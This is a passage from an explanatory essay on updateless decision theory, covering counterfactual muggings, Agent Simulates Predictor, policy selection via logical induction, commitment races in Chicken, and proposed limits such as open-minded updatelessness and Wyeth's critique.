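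The problem would be easy for an agent that knew what lay ahead. Suppose it knows it will meet a quiz host who asks whether a certain digit of pi is odd, and a mugger who bets on the same digit. It can plan to calculate the digit for the host and ignore it when dealing with the mugger. Real agents must choose a policy without knowing what they will learn or what it will be useful for.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

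A variant of this example raises the question of whether an agent should also be updateless about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that computation alone would settle. The mugger uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, she asks the agent for $100. If it is 1, she gives the agent $1,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid had the digit been 0. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $450, as before. The question is whether the agent should still pay after calculating that the digit is 0.

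Many people find paying harder to accept here than in the original case, because the digit, unlike the coin toss, could not have come out differently. Imagining that it was 1 means reasoning from false mathematics, which is what Schwarz criticised in FDT. Yet before calculating the digit, the agent had the same reason to favour paying as in the original case, and it would have gained just as much from a binding contract.

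### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with much more computing power than the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher on the problem and gives it as a case where extra computing power appears to hurt the agent. The agent can run the predictor's whole program to find out what is in the opaque box. Whatever the agent finds, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If the predictor can work out, by some shorter argument, that the agent will reason this way, it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that could not run the predictor's program might take one box and get $1,000,000.

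In Vladimir Slepnev's formal version, a weak predictor can be accurate. She has less time than the agent but reasons from stronger axioms, so she can prove what the agent will do without running its whole calculation. The agent is in much the same position as someone looking into transparent boxes, except that it has discovered the contents by calculation.

Kosoy was never convinced that this is a fair problem. Her joke about the one-line "predictor" was partly a warning that a predictor can be too weak to be worth responding to. She also doubts that a predictor can be reliable against a much stronger agent, since the agent could calculate the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no special reason to, so the predictor need not expect it. An agent that finds the box full would gain $1,000 by falsifying the prediction, but an agent that predictably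 did so would not find the box full.

Another doubt about fairness is that the strict definition used earlier may exclude problems that agents with limited computing power could really face. Under that definition, a problem is unfair if payoffs depend on how an agent reaches its choice. A slow predictor might be able to follow a short argument for taking one box but not a long simulation that leads to the same choice. Two agents that both take one box could then find different amounts in it, which makes the problem unfair. Still, this predictor differs from one who rewards choosing alphabetically, because she rewards any method she can follow that leads to one-boxing.

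### Logical induction and policy selection

An agent that chooses a policy before finishing its calculations needs probabilities for their results. Logical induction supplies these by simulating a market in which computer programs trade shares in mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no sufficiently fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

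If no fast program can find a pattern in certain distant binary digits of pi, shares that pay $1 if a particular digit is 1 will settle at about 50 cents. If 70% of the digits in an easily recognised group were 1, a trader could keep buying those shares at 50 cents and make money, so their prices would have to rise. Once a particular digit has been calculated, the price of its share moves towards $0 or $1. These guarantees apply to the long run and imply almost nothing about the quality of the early prices.

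In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski uses such a market to make an agent partly updateless. An agent with time for n steps of thought pauses after a much smaller number, f(n), and chooses a policy by the market's current prices. The policy is a program that takes the later, better-informed prices as input and returns an act. If f(n) is the square root of n, an agent with a million steps chooses its policy after 1,000, and the policy determines how the agent uses the results of the other 999,000. One available policy is to wait and then do whatever looks best.

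In the digit-of-pi mugging, this agent pays if 1,000 steps are too few to calculate the digit, because paying is worth $450 by the early prices. It keeps that policy even if it later works out that the digit is 0. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it chooses its policy before it can simulate the predictor, but the predictor has enough time to work out what it chose. The agent therefore one-boxes and gets the million.

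The policy can also exploit the predictor's exact rule. Suppose she fills the opaque box if the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%. A policy that takes one box 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise averages $1,000,050. If she instead puts in money in proportion to the chance of one-boxing, the best policy is to always take one box.

### Where policy selection fails

The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the facts it ought to ignore. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about when to do this. If f(n), the step at which the agent chooses, were the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent with a million steps would choose after about 20. It would then pay muggers who used much easier digits, but it would also be relying on much less sensible beliefs. Demski thinks a better choice of f would not remove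 this trade-off.

Sometimes an agent has no suitable moment to choose its policy. In another of Demski's cases, a creator builds an agent only if she predicts that it will plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent but better than never having existed. The agent will choose to plant if it selects its policy before working out that it exists, but it can't do this if its starting assumptions already imply that it exists.

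Choosing the right moment doesn't help with the troll who blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. In the earlier version, an agent that started with a high estimate for crossing kept crossing safely. Demski sketches a proof that even this agent will eventually stop crossing.

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing is worse than staying.
2. It will then cross only as an experiment.
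3. The troll will blow up the bridge on those occasions, so crossing really will be worse.
4. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing is worse" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that crossing is worse, so it stops crossing except as an experiment.

Demski had not checked the proof in detail, though he was fairly sure of the result. A more slowly growing f only delays the failure, because as long as f(n) keeps growing, the agent will eventually have time to find the proof before it chooses a policy.

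The agent might also never reconsider a bad policy, because the policy it chooses after 1,000 steps might not include a search for better ones. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming into conflict with its earlier self, and he doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

### A commitment race in Chicken

Choosing early is most dangerous when the other party is doing the same. In the earlier game of Chicken, going straight has a higher expected value than swerving for a driver who thinks the other is more than 10/11 (about 91%) likely to swerve. At 95%, committing to go straight is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, and swerving is worth 1.9. If both drivers are 95% sure that the other will swerve, both commit to going straight, and each gets −10.

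A driver who could wait, see what the other did and then give the best reply would expect 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, more than the 2.35 from committing at once. But an opponent who foresaw this would go straight and leave the driver with 0. If the driver thinks the chance of meeting such an opponent is more than about 18%, committing at once looks better than waiting.

Daniel Kokotajlo named this kind of contest in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns about the others. "Before" refers to how much each agent has worked out about the other when it commits, not necessarily to clock time. Thinking about the opponent can hurt an agent, because it may discover that the opponent has already committed and that its own best reply is to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Demski adds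 in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that the agent then has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one act, with less time to think.

One reader of Soto's essay asked how updateless agents could race, since what each program will do is already a mathematical fact. Soto answered that neither agent knows this fact while deliberating. An agent may think that choosing to go straight makes the other more likely to swerve, perhaps because the other is simulating it, and this gives it a reason to decide early. If each agent regarded the other's choice as independent of its own, neither would have this reason to hurry.

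### Commitments to fairness

Agents can also end up in conflict by trying to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose that A and B are dividing $100, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets $50. Another standard rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. A could hope for $100 and B for $50, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67, and each punishes the other for what it sees as an unfair demand.

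Yudkowsky distrusts arguments that an agent can take $9 out of $10 simply by committing first. He expects capable agents to find something better, as he thinks they can in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Kokotajlo largely agrees. His argument covered only agents that give in to credible threats because they consider the consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation came about. If most agents resist exploitation, an agent that makes early threats is likely to get damaging fights instead of concessions.

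Another of Soto's readers suggested that when an agent learns that its opponent has committed to going straight, it should go straight too, just often enough to make the opponent regret the commitment. With the payoffs used here, a 10% chance is enough. The opponent then averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, less than the 2 each would get if both swerved. The agent averages −1 in such an encounter, instead of the 0 it would get by always swerving, but it should have fewer of them. Soto thinks the opponent might not accept the agent's idea of fairness. It might instead commit to punishing agents that retaliate, and whether the agent should expect this depends, again, on its prior.

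### Why a shared prior would help

A shared prior would prevent the crash between the two drivers. Each was 95% sure that the other would swerve, but any driver that sure goes straight. If they had started from the same probabilities, including probabilities for each other's beliefs, both could have noticed this and neither could have stayed so confident. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) states the general condition that players' guesses about each other are consistent with each player maximising their own payoff only if they all expect the same Nash equilibrium. Drivers who shared a prior could both expect a public coin toss to decide who goes straight. Each would then get an average payoff of 1.5, and they would never crash.

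Demski thinks it is reasonable to assume that different versions of a single agent share a prior. The assumption often works well enough for separate people too, because they have spent years learning about the same world. But an updateless agent sets that learning aside when it chooses its policy, so there is little reason to expect two such agents' beliefs to match. Each can coordinate with other versions of itself by reasoning from its own prior, but it can't learn the other agent's prior this way.

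The agents could try to reach agreement by talking. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* suggests that a mediator, or a convincing theory of bargaining, might steer players towards one equilibrium. It adds that players transparent enough for this to work could often show each other their programs and get a better outcome than in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Soto's trade-off applies here too, because an updateless agent will let the conversation influence it only if doing so is safe according to its prior.

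Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto notes that as a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself. As agents become more capable, they may find more reliable ways to cooperate and cleverer ways to gain an advantage. Cooperation could still improve faster than cheating, but Soto thinks that claim needs a separate argument.

### Three proposed limits

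People who want some of the benefits of updatelessness without all of these dangers have suggested several limits. An agent could update on its calculations but not on its observations. It could be updateless but revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, which is called open-minded updatelessness. Or it could update on everything and use commitment devices to bind its later choices. The next table shows how each would behave.

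| | Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Digit-of-pi mugging, after calculating a 0 | Agent Simulates Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Update on calculations only** | Pay | Refuse | Take both |
| **Open-minded updatelessness** | Pay | Left open | Left open |
| **Update on everything, with commitment devices** | Pay only if already committed | Pay only if already committed | Take one only if committed before the prediction |

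### Updating on calculations but not observations

An agent that updates on its calculations never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which removes one cause of commitment races. But it loses some money to muggers who use digits of pi, and it swerves if it calculates that the other driver will go straight. One of Soto's readers was willing to accept these losses, partly because he thought such muggings would be rare. Demski also thinks it wise to be updateless about empirical facts, but he is uncomfortable treating empirical uncertainty so differently from uncertainty about calculations.

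Soto questions whether there is a sharp line between them. The reader thought the line was clear enough, since we can define an agent that is updateless about what it senses and updateful about what it calculates internally. This works as a definition, but it can give odd results. An agent that calculates the digit of pi itself would refuse to pay the mugger, but one that reads the same digit on a calculator's screen would pay, because it has made an observation.

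Soto's more serious worry is that, even if everyone agreed where the line was, some other agents might gain by committing before they did their calculations. An agent that expects this has a reason to commit early too. The reader suggested that the agent could bind itself only in the few cases where that would help, but Soto replied that it would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much about anything.

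### Revising the prior for new possibilities

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents that discover possibilities they had never thought of. Suppose, for example, that Alice is playing Chicken against a driver who moves first, after perfectly predicting how she will respond. She plans to go straight whatever she sees, so she expects the other driver to swerve, but the other driver goes straight. It then occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

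A closed-minded agent would keep to its original policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of stubborn drivers, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If c is the prior probability of a stubborn driver, going straight whatever happens is worth

3(1 − c) − 10c = 3 − 13c

Swerving when the other driver goes straight is worth 0 to Alice, because a predictor who foresees it will also go straight. She should therefore swerve if c exceeds 3/13, or about 23%, so she swerves if she considers the two types of driver equally likely. Macé and colleagues use different payoffs, which give a threshold of 10%.

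If c is only 10%, she goes straight and crashes. She can foresee the crash, because the ordinary predictor would have swerved, so a driver who is still going straight must be stubborn. Open-minded updatelessness therefore doesn't avoid cases like Bomb. The agent changes its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, but not when it learns which possibility is actual.

An opponent can exploit this openness. If c is above the threshold, an ordinary predictor can go straight, knowing that this will make Alice think of stubborn drivers and swerve. She then gets 0, but would have got 3 against this opponent if she had refused to reconsider. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent loses value by making revocable commitments.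 Macé and colleagues replied that the agent loses nothing when value is judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

The agent still needs a probability for the new possibility. One popular rule keeps the ratios between its old probabilities the same, but doesn't determine the new one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can already accommodate such discoveries. If so, the agent might not need a new theory of belief. But even if Alice had reserved 10% for "something I have not thought of", she could hardly have planned how to drive against it.

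### Updating on everything and using commitment devices

An agent that updates on everything can still commit itself in advance by signing contracts, posting bonds or rewriting its own code. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But the agent must know about the problem in time. If it first hears of a counterfactual mugger after the coin has landed, it gets nothing from the mugger.

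Commitments also vary in what they can achieve. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), an agent can sometimes help everyone by unconditionally giving up some of its options, if this removes a threat. But no unconditional promise leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because an opponent who is certain the agent will cooperate does best by defecting, for a payoff of 3. A promise to cooperate only if the other agent has made a matching promise can work, but the agents may have to reveal their strategies or source code to each other. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) expresses hope that AIs could use such conditional promises, but warns that the same abilities would let them lock in incompatible demands. An updateful agent with a reliable commitment device can therefore enter a commitment race as easily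 as an updateless one.

### Wyeth's critique of UDT

Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that UDT takes consistency too far. An ordinary agent with a poor prior can often correct its beliefs through experience, but a UDT agent must keep every commitment that would have looked good under its prior, whatever it has learned since. If the prior includes beliefs about mathematics, the agent might follow a foolish strategy forever because it once made a mathematical mistake.

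Wyeth found that supporters of UDT do not agree on how early this prior should be. If a predictor examined the agent's code before deciding whether to build it, the agent might have to use a prior from before it existed, which would contain no information about the universe. A prior from shortly after its creation could include some basic facts, but then it is unclear why the agent should not make its commitments at that point. Wyeth answers that it would not have had time to consider them all, which makes UDT partly a theory about limited computing power.

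As an alternative, Wyeth suggests using EDT to choose a policy based on everything the agent currently knows. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT". It should do well in Newcomb-like problems that it anticipates, and it can use whatever mathematics it has already worked out. But a newly built agent might rewrite itself before it knew much, and a series of such changes could leave it with a policy that nobody understands. Wyeth would therefore let a new agent modify itself only if someone can safely undo the changes and restart it. The agent's safety then depends on its supervisors as well as its decision theory.

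### Where the prior comes from

Demski had raised a similar worry in *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024). He imagines a mugger who returns every week and uses the result of the same coin toss each time. A UDT agent pays $100 a week forever, because under its prior each payment is as likely as a $10,000 reward. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a result it knows did not happen. Some readers saw nothing wrong with this, and one pointed out that it is much like agreeing once to a recurring payment.

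His other example, Lizard World, is harder to accept. Suppose the agent's prior gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 that it will live among lizards who pay $1 million to anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. By the prior, refusing a single mugging is worth $1,000 and paying is worth about $450. A UDT agent on Earth refuses, and it would still refuse after a lifetime without seeing any lizards. An updateful agent can at least ignore the lizards once it knows it is on Earth.

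One reader replied that other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour, so their effects could cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger, but he does not expect everything to cancel. He thinks the agent's behaviour will often depend more on imaginary worlds than on what it knows about its own world, unless somebody designs the prior with this problem in mind.

Demski considers, without firmly endorsing, a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent follows UDT but gradually updates its prior. On day 100 it might use its beliefs from day 10, and on day 10,000 its beliefs from day 100. If it saw the coin on day 10, it would pay the weekly mugger until day 100 and then stop. Soto points out that the agent still gives up its strategic advantage whenever it updates, so on any one occasion it can benefit from updatelessness or from learning, but not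 both.

Bargaining between the possible results of the toss, as in Geometric UDT, could also lead the agent to pay only some of the time. Suppose the mugger will come five times and the agent has $500. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails, it pays twice. Paying twice leaves it with $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, while paying three times would leave it with $200 and $30,500. The first pair has a slightly larger product.

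Someone building a UDT agent has to give it a prior. Demski imagines a builder who knows exactly what people value but has two candidates for the prior that best represents human beliefs. Using the wrong one could be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. If the agent can work out which is right, the builder will want it to learn this and act accordingly, not remain updateless about the question. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, since we are still trying to work out our own priors. Soto objects that an opponent might exploit this kind of update like any other. Demski is willing to assume in his idealised theory that this will not happen, provided the agent would still behave fairly sensibly if it did.

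*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that designers who build a prior into an agent should evaluate that prior too, and so should judge the agent's policy by their own beliefs or a third party's rather than the agent's. For example, the UDT agent that gives every fair coin a 95% chance of landing heads does well by its own prior when it refuses the counterfactual mugger, but badly by the prior of a designer who knows the coin is fair.
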